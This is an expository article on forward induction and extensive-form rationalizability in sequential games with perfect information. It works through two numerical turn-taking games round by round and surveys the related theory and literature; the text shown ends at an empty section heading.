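# Forward induction and extensive-form rationalizability in perfect-information games: theory and laboratory tests

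## Sequential games and the problem of the unexpected move

In a game where players move one after another, a player who uses forward induction asks what aim would have made the other player's past moves rational, and expects him to keep pursuing it. Backward induction, the more familiar method, works from the last decision in a game to the first and assumes a rational choice at each point, whatever happened before. In 1984 the economist David Pearce proposed extensive-form rationalizability, which formalizes forward induction by removing strategies round by round. In most games where players see every earlier move, the two methods predict the same course of play, but they can prescribe different choices after a move that neither predicts.

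Game theorists draw a sequential game as a tree. Each branching point belongs to one player, each branch is a possible move, and each path ends with a payoff for every player. The game has perfect information when players move one at a time and each of them sees every earlier move. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, describes this as ruling out secret or simultaneous moves. Chess has perfect information, but poker does not because players cannot see each other's cards.

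### Game 1

The following game has two players and at most four turns. Each pair of payoffs lists the first mover's payoff first.

| Turn | Who moves | Ends the game | Continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First mover | a: (4, 1) | b |
| 2 | Second mover | c: (1, 2) | d |
| 3 | First mover | e: (3, 1) | f |
| 4 | Second mover | g: (1, 4) or h: (6, 3) | – |

Reny (1992) introduced a game with this structure in *Backward Induction, Normal Form Perfection and Explicable Equilibria*. For *What Drives People's Choices in Turn-Taking Games, if not Game-Theoretic Rationality?*, Ghosh, Heifetz and colleagues (2017) had students play a variant of it against a computer. Game 1 is a numerical game with the same structure.

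A strategy is a complete plan that names a choice for every point where the player might have to move, including points that the plan itself keeps the game from reaching. The first mover has four strategies (a;e, a;f, b;e and b;f), and so does the second mover (c;g, c;h, d;g and d;h). Even a strategy that stops the game at once must include a later choice for the first mover, because the second mover's choice on turn 2 depends on what she expects him to do on turn 3. The outcome is the sequence of moves the players actually make, so a;e and a;f both lead to the outcome a, whatever strategy the second mover has chosen.

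In Brandenburger's (2001) *The Power of Paradox*, a player is rational if her strategy is a best reply to her beliefs about what the others will do, meaning that it maximizes her expected payoff given those beliefs. If the first mover is sure of d;h, his best reply is b;f, which earns 6. If he is sure of c;g, his best reply is to stop with a. A strategy is strictly dominated when some other strategy earns more no matter what the opponent does. For example, b;e is strictly dominated because it earns at most 3, while stopping at once earns 4. Lecture notes from Columbia University present Pearce's theorem that a strategy is a best reply to no belief exactly when it is strictly dominated, as long as random mixtures of strategies also count as possible dominators.

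Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently introduced rationalizability. With two players, it can be found by deleting every strictly dominated strategy, then deleting any that are strictly dominated among those left, and repeating until no more can be deleted. The remaining strategies are the rationalizable ones, which players might choose if they are rational, know that the others are rational, know that the others know it, and so on.

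In Game 1 this process removes only b;e, in the first round, and then stops. A second mover who is certain of a expects a payoff of 1 from all four of her plans, so each of them is a best reply, even d;h, which has her taking 3 on the last turn when she could have 4. While d;h survives, the first mover can justify b;f by believing that d;h is more than 60 per cent likely, since b;f earns 6 against d;h and 1 against her other plans (6p + 1 − p exceeds 4 when p is above 0.6). Plans like d;h survive because the test requires only that a plan suit the beliefs a player holds before play begins, and a bad choice on a turn that she is sure will never come does not lower her expected payoff.

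Backward induction closes this gap by judging each choice at its own turn, starting from the last.

- On turn 4 the second mover compares 4 from g with 3 from h and takes g, which leaves the first mover with 1.
- On turn 3 he therefore compares 3 from e with 1 from f and takes e.
- On turn 2 she compares 2 from c with the 1 she would get if she continued and he then stopped. She takes c.
- On turn 1 he compares 4 from a with 1 from b and takes a.

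The solution is a;e for the first mover and c;g for the second, so the outcome is a, with payoffs (4, 1). Both players would prefer h, with payoffs (6, 3), but they cannot reach it because the second mover does better with g on the last turn.

### Three ways to read the move b

Suppose that the first mover plays b anyway. The second mover then has to choose on a turn that, according to backward induction, is never reached. Her choice depends on the probability q that he will play f on turn 3. Stopping gives her 2. Continuing gives her 1 if he plays e and 4 if he plays f (since she will then take g), so her expected payoff is 1 + 3q. She should therefore continue if q is above one third.

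To decide what to believe about q, she has to reject part of the reasoning that led to a. If he maximizes his payoff and expects her to choose g at the end, he has no reason to choose b, because it can then earn him at most 3. So after b, she cannot believe both that he is rational and that he expects her to play rationally.

He may have meant to play a and slipped, in which case he will choose as carefully as ever on turn 3, q is 0, and she should stop with c. This reading fits backward induction, though backward induction requires only that b reveal nothing about his next move. Andrés Perea's *Backward Induction versus Forward Induction Reasoning* (2010) describes a player who reasons this way as taking past choices for granted and drawing no new conclusions from them. Ghosh, Heifetz and Verbrugge (2016), in *Do players reason by forward induction in dynamic perfect information games?*,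 call the attitude "relentlessly reborn optimism", since players must keep expecting rational choices however badly the others have played so far. The optimism may be naive, but Baltag, Smets and Zvesper (2009), in *Keep "hoping" for rationality*, give a logic in which a player can consistently go on believing in someone's rationality after learning that he has acted irrationally, because what counts as rational changes as the players learn more.

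She might instead conclude that he is unreliable in general, perhaps because he is careless or never worked through the tree. If she thinks he is as likely to play f as e, continuing is worth 2.5 to her on average against a sure 2, so she continues unless she dislikes risk. If she thinks the chance of f is only one in five, she stops. We therefore can't predict her move from this interpretation without specifying how unreliable he is. Ghosh and colleagues consider a related case, in which he chooses sensibly on turn 3 but has no idea what she will do afterwards. If he thinks g and h are equally likely, f is worth 3.5 to him on average against a sure 3 from e, but a moderate dislike of risk could lead him to choose e instead.

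The inference from b to unreliability works only because the same person moves again. In *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox* (Asheim, 2022), players can learn about an opponent from that opponent's earlier moves, but not from another opponent's. If everyone moves only once, and no player's choice decides between endings that give her the same payoff, only backward-induction strategies survive Asheim's procedure. If someone moves more than once, outcomes that conflict with backward induction can also survive.

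Learning from a surprising move is also different from having doubts about other players beforehand. Rosenthal gave an example of prior doubt in which a player makes the better of two choices with probability 0.5 plus 0.4 times the difference in payoff, capped at 1. In his game the doubts build up from the end of the tree to the beginning. The last player chooses correctly with probability 0.9 and the one before with probability 0.78, and players near the start are certain to continue, contrary to the backward-induction solution. But under the same rule, the first mover in Game 1 is certain to play a, because his expected payoff from continuing is so much lower. This is only an illustration, since the 0.4 is specific to Rosenthal's payoff scale. A second mover with such prior doubts would find b just as surprising as one without them, and she would still have to decide how to interpret it.

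Under forward induction, the second mover treats b as a purposeful choice. Battigalli (1997), in *On Rationalizability in Extensive Games*, states the underlying principle that a player should use everything she has learned about her opponents' past behavior to improve her predictions, assuming they are rational. The first mover gave up a certain 4 to play b. The only ending that pays him more is h, with 6, and only the plan b;f can reach it. The second mover should therefore expect f, continue with d, and then take her 4 with g, leaving him with 1.

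A bluff cannot rationalize b in Game 1. Brandenburger describes a bluff in a similar game, where a player continues in the hope that the other will expect her to continue again, but plans to stop at her next turn. In Game 1, that plan would take the first mover to e and a payoff of 3, which is less than he gave up by playing b.

Even on the purposeful reading, he is making a mistake. He can only be aiming at h if he thinks she will probably choose 3 over 4 on the last turn, and she knows she will not. She therefore credits him with a sensible plan based on a false belief about her. We cannot tell from the payoffs alone whether this is more plausible than a slip. Her choice of d does not show that she reasoned this way either, since d is also her best choice if she thinks he is erratic enough that f has more than a one-in-three chance.

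### Where the difficulty was raised

Rosenthal raised the problem in 1981 with a simple game. Player 1 can take x dollars and stop, or leave the decision to Player 2, who then chooses between nothing for both players and a million dollars for Player 1 with one dollar for himself. If Player 2 prefers a dollar to nothing, Player 1 gets a million by leaving the decision to him. Yet most of the people Rosenthal asked would take some smaller sum instead, even when he told them that Player 2 was very sensible. In a longer game he described, the second player, if he ever gets to move, has clear evidence that the first is not following any equilibrium strategy. (In an equilibrium, no player could gain by changing strategy alone.) Rosenthal asked whether the second player should ignore this evidence or allow for the chance that the first will act against his own interest again.

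Rosenthal gave several reasons why a player might expect others to stray from the backward-induction solution. The others might make a mistake, decide that analyzing the full tree isn't worth the effort, or hold a different view of what is rational, or their circumstances might not be quite as the game describes them. He advised players to assign subjective probabilities to later moves and choose accordingly, but he offered no general rule for finding those probabilities. He also thought it hopeless to say anything sensible about the second player's decision without information missing from the tree.

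Ken Binmore questioned the rationality of backward induction in a 1987 paper. He later judged that one of his claims had become generally accepted, namely that rational players would not necessarily keep to their backward-induction strategies after someone had departed from them. Kaushik Basu stated his conclusion in the title of a 1990 paper, *On the Non-existence of a Rationality Definition for Extensive Games*. In *Rationality in Extensive-Form Games*, Reny (1992) supposes that anyone in any strategic situation can look up the rational decision in a book called "Theory of Games", and asks whether the book could ever recommend a strategy that backward induction does not. In *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games*, Reny (1995) argues that rationality cannot remain a common belief throughout every possible play of a particular perfect-information game, and that once the common belief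 can lapse, departing from backward induction can be perfectly rational.

Robert Aumann's *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) gives the best-known reply, a proof that play reaches the backward-induction outcome if there is common knowledge of rationality. Because the proof covers only games in which that assumption holds, it is less helpful to a second mover who has just seen the unexpected move b and has to work out which part of the assumption failed.

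Pearce's proposal predates most of this argument. Unlike Rosenthal, who looked outside the tree for information, Pearce used some from inside it, such as the payoff of 4 that the first mover turned down. *Backward Induction versus Forward Induction Reasoning* describes a player who asks at each of her turns whether rational opponents could have brought the game there. If they could, she must believe that her opponents are rational. She then asks whether opponents who also believe in the rationality of others could have done so, and continues in this way as far as the moves allow.

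Battigalli reports that Reny and Basu also objected to extensive-form rationalizability, because players seem to assume common knowledge of rationality even at points that no rationalizable strategy can reach, which sounds like a contradiction. He answered that the theory requires common belief in rationality only at the start of the game. A player who sees a move that this belief cannot explain adopts the strongest hypothesis about her opponents that still fits what they have done.

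## How extensive-form rationalizability removes strategies

Ordinary rationalizability cannot remove d;h in Game 1 because it only requires a strategy to be optimal given what the player believes before play begins. Extensive-form rationalizability also requires the strategy to be optimal at every turn of hers that it could lead to, given what she would believe there. We therefore have to specify players' beliefs at every point in the tree, including points they are sure the game will not reach.

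Recent papers usually call the procedure strong rationalizability. *Belief change, Rationality, and Strategic Reasoning in Sequential Games* (Battigalli, Catonini and Manili, 2021) avoids the older name, extensive-form rationalizability, because rationalizability can be extended to sequential games in several ways.

### Beliefs at every point in the tree

A history is the sequence of moves made up to some point in the game. Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2001), in *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning*, represent a player's beliefs by a conditional probability system, a concept from the mathematician Alfréd Rényi. For every history she could observe, the system contains a probability distribution over the opponent's strategies. Each distribution has to fit its history, so after b the second mover gives no weight to a;e or a;f. The distributions also have to fit one another, according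 to the chain rule. If C, D and E are sets of the opponent's strategies, with E inside D and D inside C, then

μ(E | C) = μ(E | D) × μ(D | C),

where μ(E | C) is the probability she gives to E when all she knows is that his strategy belongs to C.

Suppose the second mover in Game 1 initially assigns probability 0.9 to the two strategies that begin with a, 0.06 to b;e and 0.04 to b;f. After b, the chain rule requires her to assign 0.6 to b;e and 0.4 to b;f. Her expected payoff from continuing is then 1 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.2, slightly more than the 2 she gets by stopping. But if she is initially certain of a, then b has probability 0. Both sides of the equation are then 0 whatever she believes after b, so the chain rule allows any new belief about e and f. Forward induction is a proposal for how she should form that belief.

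Without the chain rule, a player could defeat her own plans. In an example from Battigalli and colleagues, Isa can take 2 at once or pass. If she passes, she can take 1 or pass again, and after a second pass Joe chooses between an ending worth 4 to her and one worth 0. Suppose she first thinks the chance of 4 is above one half, so she passes, intending to pass again. If she then put the chance below one quarter, she would stop and take 1, having just turned down 2. The chain rule prevents this change of belief because Joe has not moved in the meantime, so she has learned nothing new about him. Battigalli and colleagues also compare a weak version of the rule, which links beliefs only along a single path of play, with stricter ones, and prove that the same strategies survive under all of them.

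A strategy is a sequential best reply to a conditional probability system if it is optimal at every history it allows. In symbols, U(s, μ(· | h)) ≥ U(s′, μ(· | h)) for every history h that s allows and every strategy s′ that also allows h, where U is the expected payoff. The strategy d;h is not a sequential best reply to any conditional probability system, because it allows the last turn, where g gives the player 4 and h gives her 3 whatever she believed earlier.

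The test does not cover choices at turns that a strategy rules out, so c;g and c;h get the same result, as do a;e and a;f. Below, c stands for the first pair and a for the second. A stricter test would require a sensible choice even at excluded turns, which is consistent with Ghosh and colleagues listing only a;e, not a;f, as the first mover's solution to Game 1. Battigalli and colleagues show that every strategy that passes the looser test produces the same behavior as some strategy that passes the stricter one, so an observer could not tell from play which test the players had used.

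A player strongly believes a hypothesis E about her opponent if she gives it probability 1 as long as the moves so far do not contradict it. Formally, μ(E | h) = 1 at every history h that some strategy in E allows. Once a move contradicts E, strong belief in E does not restrict her beliefs.

This makes strong belief behave differently from ordinary belief. Suppose the second mover is certain that the first mover will play a, but would expect b;e if she saw b. She strongly believes that he will play a, because seeing b would refute that hypothesis, and strong belief doesn't restrict what she believes after that. She does not strongly believe that he will play either a or b;f, because she would abandon that hypothesis on seeing b even though b is consistent with it. Under ordinary belief, anyone who believes that he will play a also believes that he will play a or b;f. Battigalli and Siniscalchi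 call strong belief's violation of this implication a failure of monotonicity, and it affects how the procedure has to be set up.

### The rule for each round

Let X(n) be the set of the first mover's strategies that remain after n rounds, and Y(n) the set of the second mover's. X(0) and Y(0) contain all their strategies. The next round applies the same rule to both players at once:

- X(n+1) contains every strategy that is a sequential best reply to some conditional probability system in which the first mover strongly believes each of Y(0), Y(1), …, Y(n).
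- Y(n+1) contains every strategy that is a sequential best reply to some conditional probability system in which the second mover strongly believes each of X(0), X(1), …, X(n).

In a finite game, the sets eventually stop shrinking, and each player has at least one strategy left. These remaining strategies are the extensive-form rationalizable ones. Round 1 keeps every strategy that is rational under some belief, since strong belief in X(0) or Y(0) rules out no beliefs. Round 2 also requires each player to keep believing that the other is rational as long as the other's moves are consistent with rationality. Later rounds build on this in the same way, and the full set of assumptions is called common strong belief in rationality.

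The rule has to list every earlier set because strong belief is not monotonic. A player can strongly believe X(2) without strongly believing X(1), even though X(2) lies inside X(1). When all the sets are listed, a player who sees a move inconsistent with X(2) must still believe X(1) if X(1) can explain the move. This is the best-rationalization principle from Battigalli's *Strategic Rationality Orderings* (1996), under which a player credits her opponents with the highest degree of strategic reasoning consistent with their moves.

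### Game 1 round by round

The table gives the payoffs in Game 1 for each pair of strategies, with the first mover's payoff first.

| | c | d;g | d;h |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4, 1 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| b;e | 1, 2 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| b;f | 1, 2 | 1, 4 | 6, 3 |

Round 1 removes the first mover's strategy b;e, as ordinary rationalizability does, and keeps b;f, which is optimal if he gives d;h a probability of at least 0.6. Playing f must also be optimal for him at turn 3, which requires that he then give h a probability of at least 0.4. The chain rule guarantees this, since seeing d can only raise the probability he gives d;h. For the second mover, round 1 removes d;h. It keeps c, which is optimal if she would expect e after b, and d;g, which is optimal if she would expect f.

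In round 2 the first mover believes that the second mover will play c or d;g. Against either one, b;f earns him 1, which is less than a earns him, so he drops b;f and only a remains. In the same round, the second mover strongly believes that he will play a or b;f. Only b;f includes b, so if she sees b, she expects f. She then drops c, because it would earn her 2 and d;g would earn her 4.

Round 3 removes no strategies, but it shows how the fallback works. The second mover now strongly believes both X(2), which contains only a, and X(1), which contains a and b;f. Before play she is certain of a. If she sees b, she has to give up X(2) and fall back on X(1), so she expects f as before. The procedure ends with a for the first mover and d;g for the second. Battigalli and Siniscalchi describe the same fallback in Reny's original game, which has this structure but different payoffs. There too, the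 second mover keeps the belief that the first mover is rational and gives up the belief that he counts on her being rational.

If the rule had required strong belief only in the latest set, c would have returned in round 3. X(2) contains only a, so after b she could have believed anything, including that he was playing b;e, to which c is the best reply. She would then be attributing his move to a strategy that no rational first mover would choose, even though a rational strategy could also explain it.

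### Game 2 and the foregone payoff

Game 2, also from the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, is identical to Game 1 except that the first mover gets 2 instead of 4 after a. The game after b is unchanged, as are all the second mover's payoffs.

Round 1 now removes only d;h. The first mover can justify b;e by giving d;g a probability of at least one half, since b;e then earns him at least 2 on average. He can also justify b;f, for example if he is certain of d;h.

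In round 2 the first mover can no longer expect the second mover to play d;h. Against both c and d;g, b;f earns him 1 and a earns him 2, so he drops b;f. The second mover drops no strategies in this round, because X(1) still contains both b;e and b;f, and she may expect either of them after b.

In round 3 she strongly believes X(2), which contains a and b;e. If she sees b, she expects e. Continuing would then earn her 1 and stopping would earn her 2, so she drops d;g. In round 4 he is sure she will play c. Against c, b earns him 1 and a earns him 2, so he drops b;e. That leaves a and c, which is also the backward-induction solution. If he played b anyway, she would revert to believing X(3), which still contains b;e, and she would stop.

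| Round | Game 1: first mover loses | Game 1: second mover loses | Game 2: first mover loses | Game 2: second mover loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b;e | d;h | – | d;h |
| 2 | b;f | c | b;f | – |
| 3 | – | – | – | d;g |
| 4 | – | – | b;e | – |
| Remaining | a | d;g | a | c |

So the second mover should continue after b in Game 1 and stop after b in Game 2, although she faces the same choices and payoffs from that point on. The only difference is what the first mover gave up to get there. If he turned down 4, he can't have been aiming for the 3 at e, so he must have been aiming for the 6 at h. If he turned down 2, he could have been aiming for either.

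In Game 2 she has to choose between these two explanations. To aim for h, he must see a chance of at least 0.4 that she would irrationally take 3 on the last turn, if the game got that far, when she could have 4. To aim for e, he only has to think that she will continue on turn 2, which would be rational for her if she expected f, as Ghosh and colleagues explain for a game with the same structure. She would expect f only if she thought he was counting on an irrational choice from her. Both plans therefore rest on someone's mistaken belief, but only b;e is consistent with him believing that she is rational, so the best-rationalization principle selects it.

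This strategy is the bluff that made no sense in Game 1. The first mover continues, hoping the second mover will think he wants the 6, and then stops at e with 3, one more than he gave up by continuing. The bluff fails because she expects him to stop at e.

The same reasoning applies to other values of the foregone payoff. Between 1 and 3, the elimination runs as in Game 2, and between 3 and 6, it runs as in Game 1. Above 6, no strategy that begins with b is rational, so X(1) contains only a. If the second mover sees b, her beliefs are then restricted only to X(0), which contains every strategy. She may expect e or f, so both c and d;g survive.

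### From deletions to hypotheses

Pearce originally defined the procedure as a series of deletions. In each round, it compares the surviving strategies only with one another, and only at points that the opponents' surviving strategies can reach. In his 1997 paper, Battigalli observed that most recent textbooks covered ordinary rationalizability but left out the extensive-form version. He thought this was partly because Pearce's definition is hard to understand and awkward to use in proofs.

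Round 3 of Game 1 shows why the deletion procedure is hard to interpret. By then only strategy a remains for the first mover, and it never reaches the second mover's first turn, so the procedure has nothing more to check there. It keeps d;g only because an earlier round eliminated c, and it does not specify what the second mover would think if she saw b.

Battigalli restated the definition so that it restricts only beliefs and deletes no strategies. Each player has a conjecture about the others at each point where she might move, and she changes it only when the play has falsified it. The sets from successive rounds serve as increasingly strong hypotheses about the others. At every point she holds the strongest hypothesis consistent with the moves so far, and she chooses the best of all her strategies, including those the deletion procedure would have removed. He proved that this version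 and Pearce's produce the same sets in every round. In Game 1, the second mover's expectation of f now gives her a reason to choose d after b.

Battigalli showed that in perfect-information games with three or more players, it does not matter whether a player may believe that her opponents' choices are correlated.

Battigalli's restatement makes the strong assumption, which he acknowledges, that all players share the same ladder of hypotheses and know this before play begins. He asks why a player could not gain by pretending to be irrational, and gives an example in which she might hope to win 82 this way. The first mover in Game 2 has a similar temptation, because he would get more than 2 if playing b convinced the second mover that he was reckless enough to play f. According to Battigalli, extensive-form rationalizability, like most theories of sequential games, ignores such manipulation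 or at best "sterilizes" it. The ladder fixes in advance how the second mover will interpret b, so the first mover cannot influence her interpretation, but this argument against the bluff fails if people do not share such a ladder.

### Removing weakly dominated strategies

Iterated admissibility is an older procedure whose definition doesn't involve beliefs. It removes all weakly dominated strategies of all players at once, then repeats this with the strategies that are left. One strategy weakly dominates another if it never earns less against the opponent's remaining strategies and earns more against at least one of them. Here too, a random mixture of strategies can dominate a strategy.

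In Game 1, d;g weakly dominates d;h. The two earn the same against a and b;e, but against b;f, d;g earns 4 and d;h earns 3. Strict dominance could not remove d;h because of these ties. The first mover's strategy b;e is also deleted in this round. In round 2, a dominates b;f, and d;g weakly dominates c, since they earn the same against a and d;g earns more against b;f. Extensive-form rationalizability makes the same deletions in the same rounds, and the two procedures also agree round by round in Game 2.

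Battigalli proved that they agree in every round for a large class of perfect-information games without relevant ties. A game has a relevant tie if a player gets the same payoff at two different endings and her own choice can decide between them. The class includes all games in which each move either ends the game or passes the turn, as in Games 1 and 2, and all games in which nobody moves more than once on any path.

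He also shows that in these games only the players' rankings of the endings matter. Suppose that h in Game 1 paid the first mover 600 instead of 6. The first mover would then need to give d;h a probability of only about 0.005, rather than 0.6, to justify b;f. Each round would still remove the same strategies, because the procedure requires only that some belief justify a strategy, however implausible that belief is. A real second mover might well find b easier to understand as a gamble on 600 than as a gamble on 6.

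Outside this class, attitudes to risk can matter even under perfect information. Battigalli credits Faruk Gul and Phil Reny with a three-player example. The first round removes the first player's strategy of entering the game and going left at both of two later turns, but keeps the strategies in which he goes left at only one of them. The second player can leave the game or choose between two other moves. After the first round, an even mixture of those two moves dominates leaving, but neither move alone does. The procedure therefore rules out leaving only if it counts dominance by mixtures, which assumes that the players know one another's attitudes to risk.

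Another version of dominance, conditional dominance, matches extensive-form rationalizability more directly. It compares strategies at a particular point in the game, considering only strategies that allow the game to reach that point. At the last turn of Game 1, d;g strictly dominates d;h, because d;g yields 4, d;h yields 3, and no other ending is still possible. After round 1, only b;f reaches the second mover's first turn, where d;g strictly dominates c. Schipper (2023), in *Conditional Dominance in Games with Unawareness*, characterizes strong rationalizability by the repeated removal of strategies that are strictly dominated in this conditional sense. His result covers games where players may be unaware of some available moves.

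### Adding caution

Weak dominance has a natural interpretation as caution, because a player who thinks every opposing strategy is at least slightly possible will never choose a weakly dominated strategy. Extensive-form rationalizability does not require this caution, so a player may be certain of what her opponent will do.

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, in *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness*, add the requirement that in each round of prudent rationalizability, at every point in the game, a player must give positive probability to all the opponents' surviving strategies that reach that point. They define prudent rationalizability by deleting strategies, which left open whether someone could restate it in terms of beliefs, as Battigalli had done for Pearce's definition.

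Beliefs that satisfy the requirement in one round can violate it in another. In round 3 of Game 1, the second mover gives b;f probability 0 before play begins because it is no longer in the surviving set, but in round 2 she had to give it a positive probability. The beliefs permitted in round 3 are therefore not a subset of those permitted in round 2, although a ladder of hypotheses would require them to be.

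De Vito (2025), in *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle*, avoids this problem by using infinitesimals, numbers greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. A player can then treat a strategy as infinitely unlikely without ruling it out. De Vito replaces strong belief with a cautious version. At every history consistent with a hypothesis, the player considers each remaining strategy that fits the hypothesis infinitely more likely than all those that do not.

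In Game 1, a cautious second mover could give b;f an infinitesimal probability ε, give b;e the much smaller probability ε², and divide the rest between a;e and a;f. If she sees b, she can use the ordinary rule for conditional probability, because b never had probability 0. The chance of e becomes ε² / (ε + ε²), which is infinitesimal, so she expects f and continues. The different sizes of infinitesimal replace the earlier fallback from X(2) to X(1).

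De Vito proves that this procedure is equivalent to the original definition of prudent rationalizability, and that each round leaves the same strategies as the corresponding round of iterated admissibility. Iterated admissibility and extensive-form rationalizability already give the same result in Games 1 and 2, so adding caution does not change the result there.

Caution can change the result when there is a relevant tie. Suppose that e in Game 1 paid the first mover 4, the same as a. Under extensive-form rationalizability, b;e survives round 1 because a first mover who is certain that the second mover will continue is indifferent between b;e and a. The elimination then runs as in Game 2 and ends with a and c. Prudent rationalizability removes b;e in round 1 because a cautious first mover gives c some chance, which makes b;e worth less than 4. The elimination then runs as in Game 1 and ends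 with a and d;g.

Both procedures lead to the outcome a, but they prescribe opposite replies to b. The strategy d;g survives under prudent rationalizability but not under extensive-form rationalizability, even though prudent rationalizability adds a requirement. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2019) showed in an earlier version of their paper that this can happen. They conjectured that the extra requirement can never increase the number of possible paths of play.

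The difference comes from how the second mover interprets b. She can take the first mover to be incautious, sure that she will continue and willing to risk a safe 4 for another 4. Or she can take him to be cautious and gambling that she will make a mistake on the last turn. Under extensive-form rationalizability she prefers the incautious explanation, because in that explanation he expects her to choose rationally. De Vito interprets prudent rationalizability as giving caution priority, so after a surprising move a player gives up other assumptions about her opponent before she gives up the assumption that he is cautious.

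## What players are assumed to believe about one another

Under extensive-form rationalizability, a player who sees a surprising move gives up assumptions about what her opponent believes before she gives up the assumption that he is rational. In Game 1, after the move b, the second mover can no longer believe both that the first mover is rational and that he expects her to be rational. If she dropped the first belief, she could expect either e or f. She drops the second instead, and concludes that he is aiming for h because he expects her to err at the end.

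### Common strong belief in rationality

Battigalli and Siniscalchi proved that the whole elimination procedure follows from assumptions of this kind. In their model each player has a strategy and a type, which specifies what she would believe, at every history, about her opponent's strategy and type. Her beliefs about his type include beliefs about what he believes about her strategy, what he believes about her beliefs, and so on. She is rational if her strategy is a sequential best reply to her beliefs.

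The assumptions that each player strongly believes the other is rational, strongly believes that the other strongly believes this, and so on, can contradict one another, as Battigalli and Siniscalchi show with Reny's game. Game 1 has the same problem. The move b is consistent with the first mover being rational. It is also consistent with his strongly believing that the second mover is rational. She would therefore have to keep believing each of these things after b, but she cannot believe both.

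Battigalli and Siniscalchi avoid the contradiction by combining the assumptions into levels of sophistication:

- A player at level 0 is rational.
- A player at level 1 is rational and strongly believes that the other is at level 0.
- A player at level 2 meets the conditions for level 1 and also strongly believes that the other is at level 1.

Higher levels repeat the same step. R is the event that both players are rational, and SB(E) is the event that each player strongly believes the other's part of E. Level n is CSBⁿ(R), the result of applying the operator CSB(E) = E ∩ SB(E) to R n times. In Game 1, a first mover who plays b cannot be at level 1 but can still be at level 0, so the second mover believes he is at level 0.

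Players satisfy common strong belief in rationality when they meet the conditions for every level. The theorem is that, if the model contains enough types, the strategies consistent with level n are exactly those that survive n + 1 rounds of extensive-form rationalizability. Battigalli and Siniscalchi caution that this result is not "unqualified support" for the procedure. They want to make the procedure's assumptions explicit so that users can judge whether those assumptions are plausible in a given situation.

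People may not have beliefs ready for every possible surprise. Battigalli and colleagues consider a game in which Isa chooses left or right while Joe chooses whether to quit. If Isa is certain that Joe will quit, she can choose well without asking what she would think if he continued. Her beliefs about him in that case might even depend on whether she had gone left or right, though her own move is no evidence about him. A fully introspective player would notice this and make her beliefs agree. The weak version of the chain rule allows the mismatch, while the strict version rules it out. Both versions leave the same strategies under extensive-form rationalizability, but this equivalence can fail when the context of a game restricts what players may believe.

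### Why the model needs enough types

A type structure is the collection of types a model allows. It is complete if it includes a type for every possible system of conditional beliefs about the other player's strategy and type. The theorem requires completeness because a player who strongly believes in her opponent's rationality keeps that belief until a move contradicts it, and whether a move contradicts it depends on which types he could have.

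Suppose that in Game 1 every possible type of the first mover is sure that the second mover would stop with c. None of these types could rationally play b, so if he played b, she would conclude that he was irrational. She could then believe anything about his next move, including that he will choose e, and with that belief c would be her best reply. Both players would satisfy common strong belief in rationality, yet she would stop after b, as in backward induction.

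Battigalli and Friedenberg (2012), in *Forward induction reasoning revisited*, describe what can happen across all type structures. They define an extensive-form best response set, which consists of a set of strategies for each player. For every strategy in a player's set, there must be a conditional probability system that meets three conditions:

1. The strategy is a sequential best reply to it.
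2. It strongly believes the other player's set.
3. Every other sequential best reply to it is also in the player's own set.

The third condition is needed because a player who is indifferent between two strategies could rationally choose either. Battigalli and Friedenberg prove that common strong belief in rationality produces such a set in every type structure, and that every nonempty set of this kind comes from some type structure.

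In Game 1, a for the first mover and c for the second form an extensive-form best response set. He is sure she will play c, so a is his best reply. She is sure he will play a but would expect e after b, so c is her best reply. If she would expect f after b instead, a and d;g also form an extensive-form best response set. The forward-induction reply to b therefore depends on her thinking it possible that he expects her to err. A complete type structure guarantees this because it includes every belief he could have.

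The outcome can change as well. In another of Battigalli and Friedenberg's games, Ann can leave at once, which gives both players 2, but each gets 3 if she enters and both then continue, as backward induction predicts. But if every type of Ann is sure that Bob would stop, she leaves, and Bob would take any entry as proof that she is irrational. He might then fear that she would choose badly at her next turn, so stopping would be rational for him. The outcome with 2 each is thus consistent with common strong belief in rationality. Still, in two-player perfect-information games without relevant ties, every extensive-form best response set leads to the outcome of some equilibrium.

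Battigalli and Friedenberg interpret a small type structure as the context of a game, such as a social convention that everyone takes for granted. An analyst who thinks the players consider every belief possible should use extensive-form rationalizability, and one who doesn't know the context should consider all the best response sets. According to *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality* (2016), a condition on "all" that a player knows can replace completeness and still yield extensive-form rationalizability.

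### Trusting only the future

Perea's common belief in future rationality does not require players to explain past moves. *A doxastic behavioral characterization of generalized backward induction* (Bonanno, 2014) defines it to mean that players are rational, always believe in their opponents' present and future rationality, always believe that their opponents believe the same about others, and so on. After the first mover plays b in Game 1, the second mover believes that the first mover will choose rationally on turn 3 and will then expect her to choose rationally on turn 4. The second mover therefore expects e and stops.

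Bonanno reaches the same kind of result with a simpler model that does not use strategies. It contains only the beliefs that players actually have when they choose, so it does not need to specify what someone would have believed after a move that nobody made.

Catonini and Penta (2024), in *Backward Induction Reasoning beyond Backward Induction*, turn the idea into a procedure called backwards rationalizability, which also works when players move simultaneously or have private information. Like extensive-form rationalizability, it removes strategies in rounds. But after a surprising move, it requires a player to expect the opponent to continue as some surviving strategy prescribes, even if that strategy does not include the surprising move.

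Catonini and Penta require a sensible choice on every turn, including turns that the strategy itself rules out, so in Game 1 the first round removes b;e, c;h and d;h. In round 2, the first mover expects g on the last turn, so he would choose e on turn 3, and only a;e remains. In round 3, the second mover must expect e after b because a;e prescribes e on turn 3, which leaves her with c;g. Under extensive-form rationalizability, she could not base her expectations after b on a;e, because a player following a;e would have stopped at once.

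The payoff that the first mover gave up has no effect on this reasoning. Catonini and Penta prove more generally that the predictions for any later part of a game are the same as if the game had started there, a property they call continuation-game consistency. Analysts can therefore solve a long game from the end, one part at a time.

Under backwards rationalizability, the second mover may interpret b as either a mistake or a deliberate choice. Catonini and Penta call this attitude to unexpected moves "agnostic". They contrast it with belief persistence, under which players never change their beliefs about an opponent's strategy and so must attribute every deviation to a mistake. They argue that belief persistence comes from equilibrium theory and is not part of backward-induction reasoning itself.

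### A slip or a false belief

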